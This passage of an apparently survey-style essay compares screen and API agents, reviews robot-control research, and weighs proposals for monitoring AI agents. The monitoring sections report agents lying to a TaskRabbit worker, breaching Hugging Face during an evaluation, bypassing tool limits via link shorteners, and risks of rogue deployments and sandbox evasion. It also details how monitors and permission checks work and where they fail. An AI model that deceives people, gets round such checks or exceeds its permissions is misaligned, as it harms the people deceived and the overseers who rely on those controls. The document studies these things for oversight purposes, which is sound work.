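| VLNVerse | Runs ending within three metres of the target | 83.9 | 85.2 | +1.3 |
| DialNav | Runs reaching the destination | 67.4 | 63.4 | −4.0 |
| OpenSUN3D | Precision of the marked regions | 26.7 | 28.1 | +1.4 |
| MeViSv2-Text | Accuracy of the outlines, and of noticing when nothing matches | 95.8 | 94.6 | −1.2 |

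The screen agent was slightly ahead on two tasks and slightly behind on the other two. Both agents had the same operations, so coverage can't explain the result, though it could for the MCP agents that Bechard and colleagues tested. For these models, clicking a button instead of naming an operation made very little difference to performance.

This comparison is good evidence that producing coordinates, one of the extra steps used to explain the gap in the text view, is no longer a serious obstacle. It is weaker evidence about interpreting the image, because all four tasks involve images or 3D scenes, which an API can't replace with an exact line of text. Aggarwal and Welleck also designed the screens, with controls made for the task, so an agent that can use them might still struggle with a code editor or an accounting program.

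Aggarwal and Welleck also cite ApprenticeBench, a 2026 benchmark on which the strongest agents reportedly did at least as well through screens as through APIs. It comes from NeoCognition, a start-up whose agents are meant to specialise through experience, according to The Next Web's *NeoCognition raises $40M seed to build AI agents that specialise through experience*. Aggarwal and Welleck give no scores from the benchmark, so it adds only a little to their case. Bechard and colleagues' study offers stronger support, since most of the frontier models in it did nearly as well in one interface as in the other, browser or terminal.

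The training view has the most trouble explaining results on long desktop tasks. GPT-5.6 Sol did much worse on OSWorld 2.0 when Lu and colleagues confined its editing to menus and buttons and took away its notes, even though it was a 2026 model with far more screen training than Claude 3.5 Sonnet. The strongest agents seem to have reached parity on short tasks and on visual ones, but may still be well short of it on long office jobs.

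### What equal success costs

An agent can succeed as often through a screen as through an API and still take much longer and cost much more. For *Computer use is 45x More Expensive Than Structured APIs*, the software company Reflex had an agent operate the same administration panel both ways. The agent took 53 steps and used 551,000 tokens through the screen, compared with eight calls and 12,000 tokens through the API. The exact ratio may not be typical, because Reflex tested only one panel and its product generates such APIs.

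The numbers still help explain why the screen agent used more tokens. It took 6.6 times as many steps, and each step used about 6.9 times as many tokens, roughly 10,400 against 1,500. Training might well reduce the number of steps, as agents learn shortcuts and stop making unnecessary checks. It's less clear that training alone can greatly reduce the tokens used per step, because the agent still has to process screenshots.

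Letting a screen agent write code also reduces the number of steps it takes. In *CoAct-1*, Song, Dai and colleagues (2026) report that an agent that can both click and program averaged 10.15 steps per task on OSWorld, compared with 15 for leading screen agents.

Aggarwal and Welleck accept that efficiency may differ, so a difference in efficiency doesn't refute their claim about success rates. But when money or time is limited, inefficiency can also lower success rates. For example, an agent that needs 53 steps to finish a task will fail if its user stops it at 20.

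### Were text tasks just easier to reward?

Even if training explains the gap, those who favor the text explanation can reply that developers may have trained so much harder on text because it was easier to grade. They could already grade code automatically by running its tests. For screens, they first had to build imitation applications and then write the checks. The automated coding pipelines that Aggarwal and Welleck cite date from 2025, and the ones they cite for screens date from 2026.

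On this account, agents perform better in text interfaces because of their training, but they were trained that way because text has a real advantage. If so, it would be misleading to say that developers could just as easily have started with screens.

This advantage may not last. The checks examine the state of the software, regardless of how the agent changed it, so once somebody has written a check, it works equally well for screen agents. *ASIL* (2026), for example, has 380 tasks that an agent can attempt either through structured text or through screenshots and a mouse. The same evaluator inspects the final state in both cases and supplies the rewards for reinforcement learning.

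Writing the checks still takes effort. In the benchmark for *UI-Mate* (2026), a family of screen agents, each task has between one and 13 checkpoints, most of which compare the application's state before and after. Some need special code to inspect spreadsheet cells, images or generated files, and people review the instructions, weights and expected partial scores. Text seems to have an early advantage here that developers can remove with enough work, at least in software whose state they can inspect.

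Token use is a harder problem because it affects training too. With token counts like Reflex's, one practice attempt on a screen would use as many tokens as about 46 attempts through an API. A developer who spends equally on both interfaces would therefore give the model far less practice on screens. The interface could limit competence indirectly in this way, even if an agent with enough practice would do equally well on a screen.

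### Separating the two effects

We can state the disagreement more exactly. Let T(e) be an agent's score through text after an amount of training e, and let S(e) be its score through a screen. If developers have put e₁ into text and a smaller amount, e₂, into screens, the gap we observe is T(e₁) − S(e₂). It has two parts:

interface effect = T(e₁) − S(e₁)

training effect = S(e₁) − S(e₂)

Suppose an agent scores 51% through text and 23% through a screen, but would score 45% through the screen if it had been trained as much on screens as on text. Training then accounts for 22 points of the 28-point gap, and the interface accounts for the other six.

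S(e₁) is hypothetical, and it is hard to estimate because benchmarks usually test finished models and outsiders seldom know how much of each kind of training went into them. To estimate S(e₁), researchers could take two copies of one base model, train one through text and the other through screenshots on the same tasks with the same rewards, and compare them on new tasks. *ASIL* has most of what this experiment needs. Researchers would also have to decide what counts as an equal amount of training. If both copies get the same number of attempts, the screenshot copy will use much more computing power, but if both get the same computing power, the screenshot copy will get fewer attempts and its score will be lower partly for that reason.

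Scores on OSWorld have risen a great deal, but this doesn't settle the matter in favour of training, because the rise may partly reflect better scripting. The research group Epoch AI found that about 15% of OSWorld's tasks need only a terminal, and that in another 30% an agent can replace much of the screen work with commands and scripts.

Another approach is to vary how familiar the screen is, since agents should do worse on layouts they have rarely seen if training sets the gap. In *OSExpert* (2026), 50 of the 113 tasks are in two programs whose layouts are uncommon in current agents' training data, but those programs might be harder for other reasons. *A Decade in a Day* (2026) gets closer to a controlled test by using different releases of the same software. Its benchmark covers six desktop applications with at least 30 tasks each, and a script checks the file that the agent saves, so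 the goal stays the same while the menus and buttons change. A redesign can also change how many clicks a task needs, so researchers would have to account for that before attributing a lower score to unfamiliarity.

If training sets the gap, agents should also find an unfamiliar terminal hard to use, even though it is text. Bechard and colleagues' agent needed far more notes for ERPNext than for the better-documented GitLab, which gives this some support. A stricter test would be to rename every command and option in a normal Linux shell, then measure how much of an agent's advantage over using the screen remained.

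## Physical control and the ways software reaches the physical world

AI agents have lagged further behind with robots than with screens, and researchers disagree about whether both lags have the same cause. Some think handling objects is a separate problem, so progress on computers is a poor guide to progress with robots. Others think a robot is one more interface, and that models will learn to use it much as they learned to use a mouse. Results from autumn 2026 have strengthened the second view, although robots still fail at most of what people ask of them in unfamiliar places.

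### The robot data gap

A two-second delay usually does no harm when an agent clicks a button, but if a gripper closes two seconds late on a falling glass, the glass breaks. Robot movements are also continuous, so a joint can turn by 30 degrees or by 30.4, and the difference may decide whether a grip holds. Practice is slow too. A developer can run thousands of copies of a software task at once and reset them all, but a robot attempts one task at a time, and then somebody has to put everything back, which Zhu and Cai point out isn't always possible.

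In the 1980s, the roboticist Hans Moravec noticed that it was easier to make a computer play checkers like an adult than to make it see and move like a one-year-old, an observation now called Moravec's paradox. He argued that animals have had hundreds of millions of years to evolve perception and movement, which people now manage without thinking, while abstract reasoning is recent and only feels harder. *Robot butlers on the horizon?*, from the University of California research institute CITRIS, similarly reports that chatbots have become useful in everyday life today, while dexterity remains a challenge for robots.

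Ken Goldberg, a roboticist at Berkeley, estimated in *Closing the 100,000 Year "Data Gap" in Robotics* (2025) that a person would need about 100,000 years to read and view everything used to train a large vision-language model. Training a robot requires video paired with the motor commands that produced each movement, but the largest such dataset at the time held only about one year of it. Companies collect this data mainly by teleoperation, in which a person repeatedly steers a robot through a chore such as folding a towel.

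Goldberg doubted two shortcuts, simulation and online video. Simulation works well for robots that fly or walk, but it is unreliable for handling objects because a grip depends on friction and tiny deformations that are extremely hard to measure. An error of less than a millimetre can make a robot drop a glass of water. YouTube has about 35,000 years of video, but researchers can't yet recover precise three-dimensional finger movements from flat images. Goldberg accepted that relying on data would eventually work, and asked how long it would take. The Robot Report contrasts him with Elon Musk and Nvidia's Jensen Huang, who expect humanoid surgeons, factory workers and butlers within a few years.

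Goldberg advised putting robots to work on narrow jobs, using conventional engineering to make them reliable, and letting them collect data as they go. Waymo's taxis do this for driving. Ambi Robotics, which Goldberg co-founded, had collected 22 years of robot data in four years of sorting packages, but that data doesn't teach a robot unrelated tasks such as making a bed.

Goldberg and Euchner returned to the argument in January in *Robotics, Art, and the 100,000-Year Data Gap* (2026), but the figures have changed since 2025. *ZimaBlue* (2026) reports that the robot model Xiaomi-Robotics-1 uses 100,000 hours of real robot data, or about 11 years. On Goldberg's scale, that reduces the gap from a factor of 100,000 to about 9,000. ZimaBlue used only 6,000 hours of data with motor commands, plus a large amount of video without them, and reports results competitive with Xiaomi's. This is some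 evidence that ordinary video is more useful than Goldberg expected. Even so, ZimaBlue succeeded only 16.5% of the time on unfamiliar multi-step tasks in simulated kitchens.

The argument's weakest assumption is that a robot needs as much physical data as a chatbot needs text. A model that has already learned from text and pictures what a mug is, and that people hold it by the handle, may need robot data only to learn the movement.

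### Vision-language-action models

Vision-language-action models (VLAs) rely on this idea. Developers take a model that already understands images and text and train it further on robot data so that it outputs movements. *π0.7* (Ai, Amin and colleagues, 2026) describes one from the company Physical Intelligence. It consists of a vision-language model with four billion parameters and an action head, a network of 860 million parameters that produces the movements.

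Each time it runs, the action head outputs 50 rows of numbers. Most of the company's robots execute 50 rows per second, so each output is a plan for the next second. The robot carries out the first 15 or 25 rows before switching to a new plan, which the model has produced from newer images.

One reason for a separate action head is speed. A two-armed robot that needs 14 numbers per row uses 700 numbers a second, which would be thousands of tokens if a language model wrote them out as text. Another reason is that a task often has more than one right movement. If half of the people who demonstrated a task reached around a vase on the left and half on the right, a model that learned to predict the average movement would drive the gripper into the vase.

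π0.7 avoids this with a method called flow matching. The action head starts from random numbers, x₀, and adjusts them in five steps. At each step, it predicts a direction, v, and moves a fifth of the way along it:

xₖ₊₁ = xₖ + v(xₖ, observation, instruction) / 5

Suppose a joint should end up at 30 degrees and the random start is −10. If the network predicts a direction of +40 every time, the values are −2, 6, 14, 22 and 30. A different random start might lead to the route on the other side of the vase, but the result should seldom be a mix of the two routes.

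VLAs can reuse some of what they learn on one robot when they control another. π0.7 had no laundry data for one type of robot, yet it folded T-shirts with that robot about as well as expert operators did on their first attempts at steering it. If data carries over in this way, developers need to collect less of it for each new robot.

VLAs have often lacked ordinary knowledge. In *Addressing the Orchestration Gap in Generalist Robots via Physical Agency* (2026), an older VLA, π0.5, picked up and placed named objects in 95% of trials. When it had to work out which object the instruction meant, for example the thing that "controls cursor" (a computer mouse), it failed every time. Pigey, a system that puts a general-purpose model in charge of the robot, succeeded every time on both kinds of task. There were only 20 trials of each kind, but the difference is large. The result is nearly the reverse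 of Moravec's paradox, because the arm could make the movement but the robot failed to identify the object, which would be trivial for a chatbot.

### A robot as one more interface

Aggarwal and Welleck argue that robotics is where screen agents were two years ago. They expect action heads to disappear from robotics, as separate grounding models did from screen agents, until a single model writes code, uses computers and controls robots.

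The first of their two pieces of evidence comes from four competitions at ECCV, a computer vision conference. The competitions used the same four visual tasks as their comparison of screens and APIs. They entered the same screen-using agent in all four and changed only the software it operated.

| Competition | Place | Agent's score | Best other entry |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenSUN3D (marking the part of a scanned room to touch) | 1st | 25.9 | 21.5 |
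| MeViSv2-Text (picking out moving objects in video) | 2nd | 86.7 | 90.8 |
| DialNav (finding a place by talking to a guide) | 3rd | 65.3 | not given |
| VLNVerse (walking to a place described in words) | 6th | 87.3 | 90.7 |

This is impressive for an agent that nobody tuned for any of the competitions, but some of the skill came from other models it used. In OpenSUN3D, a model trained on the same kind of scans suggested regions and the agent chose among them. In the video task, a separate model traced the outlines. None of the four competitions involved touching anything, and in the navigation tasks the agent moved through a virtual building, where it could not slip or knock anything over. The results show that a screen agent can find its way around and point at the right thing, which is only part of what a robot does.

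The second piece of evidence comes from two tasks in which a pair of simulated arms handles a gift box. Aggarwal and Welleck trained π0.5 and a plain nine-billion-parameter vision-language model on the same 1,000 demonstrations of these tasks. The plain model had no action head and wrote its movements as text. It succeeded in 56% of attempts on 1,000 new versions of the tasks, and π0.5 succeeded in 59%. A three-point difference over that many attempts could easily be chance.

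So an action head isn't always necessary, but the test was narrow. Both models received one camera image per second, which is enough for handling a stationary box but too slow for catching a ball. The plain model kept up by writing actions that lasted longer. Aggarwal and Welleck accept that a humanoid, with many more motors, would need a more compact format than plain text.

The arms were also simulated, so the results don't address Goldberg's point about friction and contact. Some tasks that involve contact are hard even in simulation. In *X2Real* (2026), robot models often had close to zero success at plugging in a charger, driving a screw or putting a ring on a rod, although they got partway through the tasks.

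### A general model on a real arm

Apple researchers have gone further and used a general-purpose model without giving it any robot training themselves. In *On Agentic Manipulation Policies*, Bagherieh, Appiah Balaji and colleagues (2026) gave Claude Opus 5.5 control of a real arm through a harness called AMP1. The model writes Python code that reads the cameras and sends the gripper a list of positions, each with a time. The harness has no ready-made skill for grasping or pushing, so the model has to work out each grasp itself.

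They compared AMP1 with two specialised robot models on 12 tabletop tasks, with nine trials of each.

| System | Successes in 108 trials | Average time when successful |
|---|---|---|
| AMP1 with Claude Opus 5.5 | 104 | 280 seconds |
| FLUX 3 Action | 49 | 44 seconds |
| π0.5 | 30 | 62 seconds |

In one task, the agent had to put a bowl on a plate, but the bowl lay upside down on a bin and was too wide to grip. The agent slid the plate up against the bin and pushed the bowl off the edge onto the plate. The specialised models tended to repeat a hopeless grasp until time ran out.

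Part of AMP1's lead came from the rules of the comparison. AMP1 could clear an error after a collision and carry on, while the other systems' trials ended there. Without that help, it still succeeded in 94 trials.

Chu, Barr and their co-authors had already tested an even simpler setup in simulation. In *OpenRUA* (2026), they gave Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, a terminal on the robot's computer, some documentation and a few starter programs. The agent had to find out what kind of robot it was using. With Claude Opus 5, it succeeded in 99.0% of trials on a set of seven tasks, compared with 82.6% for programs written by human experts. On unfamiliar multi-step kitchen tasks it scored 28.1%, which is poor but better than the 16.5% ZimaBlue scored on the same benchmark with thousands of hours of robot data.

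These results count against the view that robots must wait for a dataset the size of the internet. They also complicate the case for text, because code worked very well for commanding the arm but text worked badly for perceiving the scene. When Bagherieh and colleagues replaced the camera images with written descriptions, the success rate on a simulated benchmark fell from 75.8% to 36.8%. The descriptions left out details such as whether the gripper was lined up with the object.

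The Apple agent improved with practice, without any retraining. On 42 simulated tasks for a two-armed robot, its success rate started at 26.4%. It then practiced each task up to 48 times, without demonstrations, learning only whether each attempt had succeeded. It chose which notes and useful code to save in a folder. Its success rate on new layouts rose to 84.1%.

Timing is still a strong reason to treat physical control as a separate problem. About three quarters of AMP1's 280 seconds were spent waiting for the model. The model also can't change a movement that has already started, so nearly all of the tests used objects that stay still. Bagherieh and colleagues expect cheaper, faster models and reusable code to shorten the wait. That seems plausible for clearing a table, but a robot that has to catch something will need a fast controller, even if a language model wrote it.

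### Robots in unfamiliar places

A robot that does well on its developers' own table may do badly elsewhere. *RoboColosseum* (Nguyen, Wang and colleagues, 2026) was the largest of the late-2026 tests, with 5,699 comparisons at 124 sites, including offices, homes, food courts and factories. At each site, an evaluator made up a task using whatever was there. Two systems tried it, one after the other on the same robot, and the evaluator didn't know which was which. Five of the systems were VLAs and three were general models: GPT-6 Astra, Claude Opus 5.5 and Grok 4.7.

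No system completed more than 13% of tasks in any of the six categories, which included stacking, opening and closing, and handling cloth. Across all systems, robots completed 30.7% of the tasks that evaluators rated 1 to 4 out of 10 for difficulty, but only 0.4% of those rated 9 or 10. Average progress on the hardest tasks was 3.5%.

The general models did at least as well as the specialised ones (VLAs) overall. In 901 comparisons, the general model got further in 394 and the VLA in 265, and the rest were ties. Claude and GPT-6 Astra were ahead of the VLAs by 11 to 12 percentage points of progress, while Grok was behind by 7.5.

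VLAs did much better when they were trained on the exact task. Nguyen and colleagues trained each VLA on 100 demonstrations of a task, recorded with the same robot in the same place. π0.5 then completed 84% of attempts with one type of arm and 93.6% with a two-armed robot. With the same training, no model completed any of the five tasks tested on a Unitree G1 humanoid. The humanoid's many joints and need to balance seem to be an obstacle, at least for now.

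Claude Opus 5.5 was tested in both this study and Apple's, and it succeeded in 96% of trials in one and under 13% in the other. The studies used different tasks, and Apple chose its own 12. The harness probably matters as well. Bagherieh and colleagues cite a rival harness that moves the arm one small step at a time and doesn't allow code. On 30 simulated tasks with Opus 5.5, that harness scored 25.3% and AMP1 scored 84.7%. Nobody seems to have tested AMP1 across 124 sites, which would be the obvious next step.

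The best result in homes comes from a company's test of its own product. Figure sent its humanoid robots into 30 homes they had never seen, to tidy living rooms, fold towels and make beds. *Physical AI takes robots into factory pilots and home trials* (Salvador, 2026) reports that they completed the whole task in 56% of trials, compared with 9% for a model trained without Figure's dataset of human behaviour. A Chinese news report, 爱范儿's *机器人首次“空手闯进”30个陌生家庭，进门就干活* (2026), gives the count as 237 of 420 trials, scored blind. This is far better than the G1's record, but Figure picked three chores and trained for them, while the RoboColosseum evaluators could ask for anything feasible.

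Unfamiliar places can also make a robot more dangerous. *HomeLoop* (2026) tested the open model Gemma in simulated homes, where it controlled a robot among connected household devices. Its success rate on one set of tasks fell from 60.3% in the main house to 42.0% in ten other homes. It made no prohibited interventions in the main house but made them in 15 episodes elsewhere. In seven of eight homes, for instance, it switched off the stove while a resident was cooking.

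General models may nonetheless be overtaking robot specialists. Playground, a company that runs a leaderboard for robot control, reports in *The Robot Frontier Is Accelerating* (2026) that language models held first and second place in late November, ahead of every dedicated robot model. It adds that robots are still slow and most tasks on real robots remain unsolved.

### Writing code for machines

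An agent can affect the physical world from a terminal or an API, even without good motor skills. It can write a program that moves a machine, send work to a laboratory or pay a person. Monitoring only robots would miss most of these actions.

Anthropic has twice tested Claude on programming a robot dog. In *Project Fetch* (2025), eight employees who weren't robotics experts formed two teams and tried to program the dog to fetch a beach ball. The team that could use Claude took about half as long as the team that couldn't. At the time, Claude Opus 4.1 couldn't do the work by itself and got stuck connecting to the robot.

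Less than a year later, *Project Fetch* (Ilie, Freeman and Troy, 2026) repeated the exercise with Claude Opus 4.7 working alone. On the four tasks that both human teams had finished, such as connecting to the dog's camera, Claude averaged 9 minutes 35 seconds. The team with Claude had taken 181 minutes, and the other team 361. Between the two experiments, Anthropic had made no special effort to improve its models at robotics.

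Claude still failed to fetch the ball. It could walk the dog around behind the ball, but it controlled its pushes poorly and couldn't correct well when the ball rolled off course. None of the human volunteers had managed to program this either, although a researcher with more robotics experience did. The dog came with its own walking software, so Claude never had to work out how to move the legs. A person plugged in the laptop, approved Claude's commands and told it when to go on to the next task.

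### Laboratories

Laboratories are a more worrying route than robot dogs because an agent could use a lab to make something harmful. In 2023, chemists at Carnegie Mellon University described one of the first public examples, an agent built on GPT-4 called Coscientist. It wrote instructions in the programming language of Emerald Cloud Lab, a company that runs experiments for remote customers, and the lab used them to analyse a sample of caffeine. Zhu and Cai class Coscientist among experiments that show such systems are feasible but leave open whether they can run repeatedly without supervision.

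Agents can now also operate the instruments directly. In August 2026, Anthropic released a preview of the Model Hardware Standard, a common way to connect agents to laboratory and factory equipment (Forlini, 2026). Each device gets a driver with simple commands, such as "get temperature" and "set temperature", and a file that describes the device's capabilities and safety limits. The agent sends the commands through MCP, the command line or code. When a job needs faster reactions than the model can manage, the agent writes a script that the devices run without waiting for the model.

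According to Anthropic, researchers at Carnegie Mellon used the standard to run experiments on drug doses about three times faster than before. At QuEra, a quantum computing company, an agent wrote a controller that restores a laser to the right frequency 99.3% of the time without human help. The agent achieved this fast, precise physical control by writing text, without having to control the laser itself from moment to moment.

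The equipment still imposes limits. The standard doesn't work with devices that have no programming interface, and an agent can misunderstand what is happening on the bench. At the drug company Genentech, protein samples foamed and caused errors, and researchers had to guide Claude to see that the problem was physical, not a software bug. Somebody also has to supply the samples and chemicals.

Outside laboratories can check who is ordering. A new customer generally needs an account and a way to pay, and many companies that make DNA to order screen both the customer and the requested sequence. These checks would stop an agent with no legitimate identity more easily than one working inside a company that already has an account. An identity check also doesn't reveal whether a person or an agent wrote the order.

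### Paying people

An agent can also get around its lack of hands by hiring someone. The best-known case, from OpenAI's 2023 report on GPT-4, took place in a test by the group that later became METR. GPT-4 messaged a worker on the job site TaskRabbit for help with a CAPTCHA, a puzzle websites use to keep out bots. The worker asked whether it was a robot. GPT-4 replied that it was a person with a vision impairment, and the worker solved the puzzle.

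A researcher operated the website on GPT-4's behalf, so the test was less autonomous than it sounds. Screen agents can now operate websites themselves. The job was digital, but people on the same site also assemble furniture and run errands.

Hiring people adds a safeguard that a terminal lacks, because a worker can ask questions, refuse or call the police. The TaskRabbit worker did ask the right question, but accepted a lie as the answer. Workers are most likely to refuse when a request looks wrong. A courier who collects a parcel from one address and leaves it at another has little way of knowing what the delivery is for.

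## Three proposals for where monitoring should concentrate

An agent at a terminal can program a robot, order laboratory work or pay a courier, so a company can't oversee its agents just by monitoring each kind of machine. It has to choose which activities to monitor most closely. One proposal concentrates on software work, where agents are most capable, and above all on work inside AI laboratories. Another concentrates on agents' permissions, such as the power to spend money or release code, whatever interface they use. A third would build oversight for screens and robots now, before agents get good at using them.

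### Watch software work first

OpenAI and Anthropic have both built their monitoring mainly around coding agents. The simplest reason is that most agents are used for software development. The Decoder's *AI agents are thriving in software development but barely exist anywhere else* covers an Anthropic study with that main finding.

Monitoring should concentrate first on AI laboratories, where an agent may help write the code that trains the next model or run the tests meant to show whether that model is safe. One act of sabotage there could affect everyone who later uses the model, whereas an agent at an accounting firm can damage that firm's accounts. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) maintains that misaligned models are less likely to cause a catastrophe through outside use than through use inside the company. Anthropic is judging its own products, though placing the greater risk inside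 the company hardly flatters it.

The best outside evidence comes from METR, which studied the most capable internal models at Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI, along with private information about how the companies used and monitored them. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* concludes that internal agents plausibly had the means, motive and opportunity to start a small "rogue deployment", a set of agents running without anyone's knowledge or permission. The agents could not yet have made such a deployment very hard to shut down, but METR expected that to become substantially easier within months.

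In March 2026, OpenAI described a monitoring system that covered 99.9% of its internal coding traffic. The monitor, GPT-5.4 Thinking, read everything an agent had seen and done, including its chain of thought (the reasoning a model writes out before it acts). The more serious cases went to a person within 30 minutes. In five months, the system processed tens of millions of runs and raised about 1,000 alerts of moderate severity, many of them from deliberate tests, and none at the top severity. If "tens of millions" means 30 million, that is about one moderate alert for every 30,000 runs.

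However, the 99.9% figure covered only coding traffic, and OpenAI's agents also did other work. In July, agents in a cybersecurity evaluation broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. They worked through shells and code, the interface that OpenAI watched most closely, but they were being tested, not writing software for employees. OpenAI acknowledged in its technical report on the incident that its monitoring had concentrated on internal coding, not on research workloads such as training and evaluation.

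OpenAI has since extended chain-of-thought monitoring to the training and evaluation of its frontier models, and it aims to cover every workload where a model has tools. The system is meant to notify staff within 30 minutes of finding something concerning. The most severe alerts page staff at any hour. If the people on call can't establish within another 30 minutes that the alert is false, OpenAI expects them to pause the work. It is also building a way to stop an evaluation when nobody answers.

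According to OpenAI, this system would have paged its security team more than a day before the agents breached Hugging Face. That may be right, but an alert doesn't help unless somebody acts on it. An ordinary security tool had already detected unusual network activity from the evaluation on June 27, and the staff on call decided they didn't need to stop the run. The new rule about pausing may therefore matter as much as the wider coverage.

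Anthropic's system, as the company described it in April 2026, had less uniform coverage. One monitor, running on Claude Opus 4.6, read the agents' output but not their prompts. For most employees, it covered all output with extended reasoning from the most common harnesses, and 5% of output with extended reasoning from other traffic that showed signs of tool use. A second monitor also read the prompts, but it covered only a quarter of the tool-using output from the common harnesses, 0.2% of other tool-using traffic, and anything the first monitor flagged. Filters then removed likely false alarms, and researchers read about 50 runs a week. Anthropic said the system did not cover most evaluations or reinforcement learning, which had its own monitoring.

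Evaluations were the weak point here too. Claude models got into real computer systems during tests by outside evaluators, and Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) acknowledges that the company's monitoring work had left out evaluations, especially those run by third parties. Anthropic now monitors its internal cyber evaluations with a classifier, a model that sorts actions into acceptable and unacceptable ones. If an agent tries to break out of its test environment, the classifier blocks the tool call before it runs, ends the task and alerts a person. Anthropic also extended its after-the-fact monitoring to most other internal use of agents. In August, according to the commentary *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), monitoring still did not cover some employees and some use on sensitive computing clusters.

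Both companies were therefore right to look at software work, but they focused too narrowly on the part that resembled an ordinary job. An agent being tested may need more monitoring than one fixing a bug for an engineer, because the testers have often removed its usual safeguards and given it a problem it can't solve honestly.

*Evaluating Offline Monitoring of Internal AI Agents*, from the AI governance research organisation GovAI, raises the harder objection that outsiders can't tell how well any of this works. OpenAI's evidence was that its monitor flagged every transcript that employees had flagged themselves, but employees may notice only the obvious cases. Anthropic reported how often its monitors flagged synthetic attacks, which are transcripts written to show an agent doing something harmful. Apart from one test with five transcripts, it did not report how often those attacks would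 get through the later filters and reach a person. GovAI knew of no other company that had published anything on such monitoring.

The first three figures that GovAI wants companies to publish can be multiplied together:

share of attacks caught = c × s × e

Here c is the share of the agents' output that the company monitors, s is the share of synthetic attacks that the system sends to a person, and e is the share of those that the person escalates. With values of 90%, 80% and 90%, the company would catch about 65% of attacks. This assumes that the synthetic attacks resemble real ones, which GovAI also asks companies to ensure, and that an agent is no more likely to attack in output that the company doesn't monitor. Finally, GovAI asks for the delay between an attack and its detection, because a company that catches an attack after a month may be too late.

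Without these numbers, OpenAI's zero alerts at the top severity are hard to interpret. If five serious cases had occurred, a monitor that catches half of such cases would have missed all five only 3% of the time, so zero alerts would be reassuring. A monitor that catches one in ten would have missed all five 59% of the time.

Supporters of the proposal can reply that the remedy is to give outsiders access, not to monitor something else. METR's exercise was a start, but the companies could redact non-public information and withdraw without anyone knowing. *Towards embedded evaluations for AI monitoring* (monika_j and Hobbhahn, 2026) proposes that independent evaluators work inside the developer and test specific claims about its monitors. The first claim it lists is that monitors cover every internal setting in which the company uses its models, which neither OpenAI nor Anthropic could have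 claimed in June. Hobbhahn's organisation, Apollo Research, has announced a pilot with OpenAI. Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* proposes publishing figures on how well the company oversees its agents, and Anthropic plans to give several outside organisations the same kind of access that its internal risk teams have.

### Follow the permissions

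Zhu and Cai, whose survey supplied the notation for a configured system, point out that agents increasingly mix interfaces, using an API where one exists and a screen where it doesn't. They want such agents to keep the same "policy and provenance layer" across both. The policy part decides whether the agent may take an action, and the provenance part records where the action came from and who authorised it. They warn that without a common layer, the screen becomes "a path around controls".

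Suppose a company requires a manager to approve any payment over $500. If the payments API enforces the rule, an agent can avoid it without meaning any harm, by opening the supplier's website and clicking "Pay". Attaching the rule to the company's card covers both routes. Zhu and Cai separate the decision into three stages. The model proposes an action, the harness checks it against the company's policy, and the service that would carry it out makes the final decision. Even a mistaken or hostile model causes no harm as long as one of the later checks blocks its action.

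The proposal assumes that most serious harm requires permissions from a fairly small set. To steal data, an agent needs access to the data and a way to send it out. To put a flaw into a product, it needs to get code released. According to Secure AI Now's *Frontier AI models are already misbehaving*, a newsletter article that draws on METR's findings, agents inside AI companies often have permissions comparable to those of employees, and METR knew of no company with strict requirements for human oversight of what they do.

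The best argument for this approach is that agents try another way when something blocks them. Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026) describes cases in which Claude used link-shortening services to get around limits on its web-fetching tool, reached data that was supposed to require a token or a fee, and submitted a sensitive form on a real website. Anthropic says the effects were minimal. A company that divided its monitoring by interface might send these cases to different teams, although in each one the agent acted without permission.

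Permissions also cover an agent that hires people. Zhu and Cai describe RentAHuman, a marketplace where an agent can search for workers, post a job, accept an applicant, check evidence that the job is done and release the payment, all through an API or MCP. They cite a February 2026 study of 303 jobs on the site, 99 of which were posted through an API or MCP. The full sample included jobs that involved impersonating someone or getting around identity checks. The study covered one site at one moment, and a job posted through an API may come from a person's ordinary script rather than an agent. Monitoring terminals or screens can't reveal what a hired courier does, but the payment has to come from an account that somebody controls.

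Permission checks may also hold up better if agents become harder to interpret, because a firewall can block a connection regardless of why the agent tried to make it. *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* (Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues, 2026) reports that many of the properties that let a monitor catch a misbehaving agent are weakening.

AI companies already use this approach alongside their monitors. Since the summer, OpenAI has barred its high-risk research workloads from reaching the internet directly or through another service, though some can use a controlled cache of web pages. Anthropic has cut the number of people and automated accounts with standing access to model weights and customer data, and its computing clusters block all outbound traffic by default. OpenAI recommends that customers use a Codex mode in which a second model reviews any tool call that needs elevated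 permissions before the call runs.

None of this works unless a service can identify which agent is making a request. Many of OpenAI's research workloads shared one credential for the service that supplied their software packages, so the service could not tell them apart by credential alone. In a February 2026 concept paper on identity and authorisation for software and AI agents, the US standards agency NIST asks how organisations should identify an agent, limit what it may do and link its actions to the person it acts for.

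Critics of permission checks worry most about how people respond to them. By default, Claude Code asks the user before it runs a command or changes a file, and Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* (2026) reports that users approve 93% of these requests. Most of the requests may well be harmless, so the high approval rate doesn't prove that users are careless. But Anthropic also describes "approval fatigue", in which people stop paying close attention to what they approve, and some users turn the prompts off altogether. According to The Decoder, Anthropic has advised policymakers against requiring manual approval for every action, because it slows the work without necessarily making it safer.

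The reply is to ask people less often. In auto mode, classifiers make most of the routine decisions, so a person can concentrate on the few that matter. This moves some of the trust from a tired person to a model, which also has limits. In April, Anthropic thought it likely that its Mythos Preview model could get past at least one of the sandboxes and classifiers the company used for its most autonomous internal agents.

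Two problems remain even if every check works as designed. First, harmless permissions can add up to a harmful result, as Zhu and Cai note. If an agent is allowed to read a customer list and edit a public web page, no check on either action alone would stop it from publishing the list. Second, an agent can acquire a permission that nobody gave it. OpenAI's agents had no direct internet access in July, but they reached the internet through a flaw in the package service. Somebody still has to look at the whole run, as the software-first proposal recommends.

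The two methods also differ in timing. Most internal monitoring at OpenAI and Anthropic is done by reviewing runs after the agent has acted. Anthropic considers this a significant defence against threats the company can recover from. It is much less useful against a leak or a large payment, which a check has to stop before it happens.

### Build oversight before agents catch up

Preparing early has no advocate as prominent as OpenAI and Anthropic, which both advocate monitoring coding agents, but several sources include parts of the case for it. Zhu and Cai's research agenda includes "staged physical validation", in which an agent gets more freedom with real equipment only as evidence accumulates that it can use the equipment safely. The Decoder reports that Anthropic expects highly autonomous agents in high-risk work to become more common as agents spread beyond software engineering.

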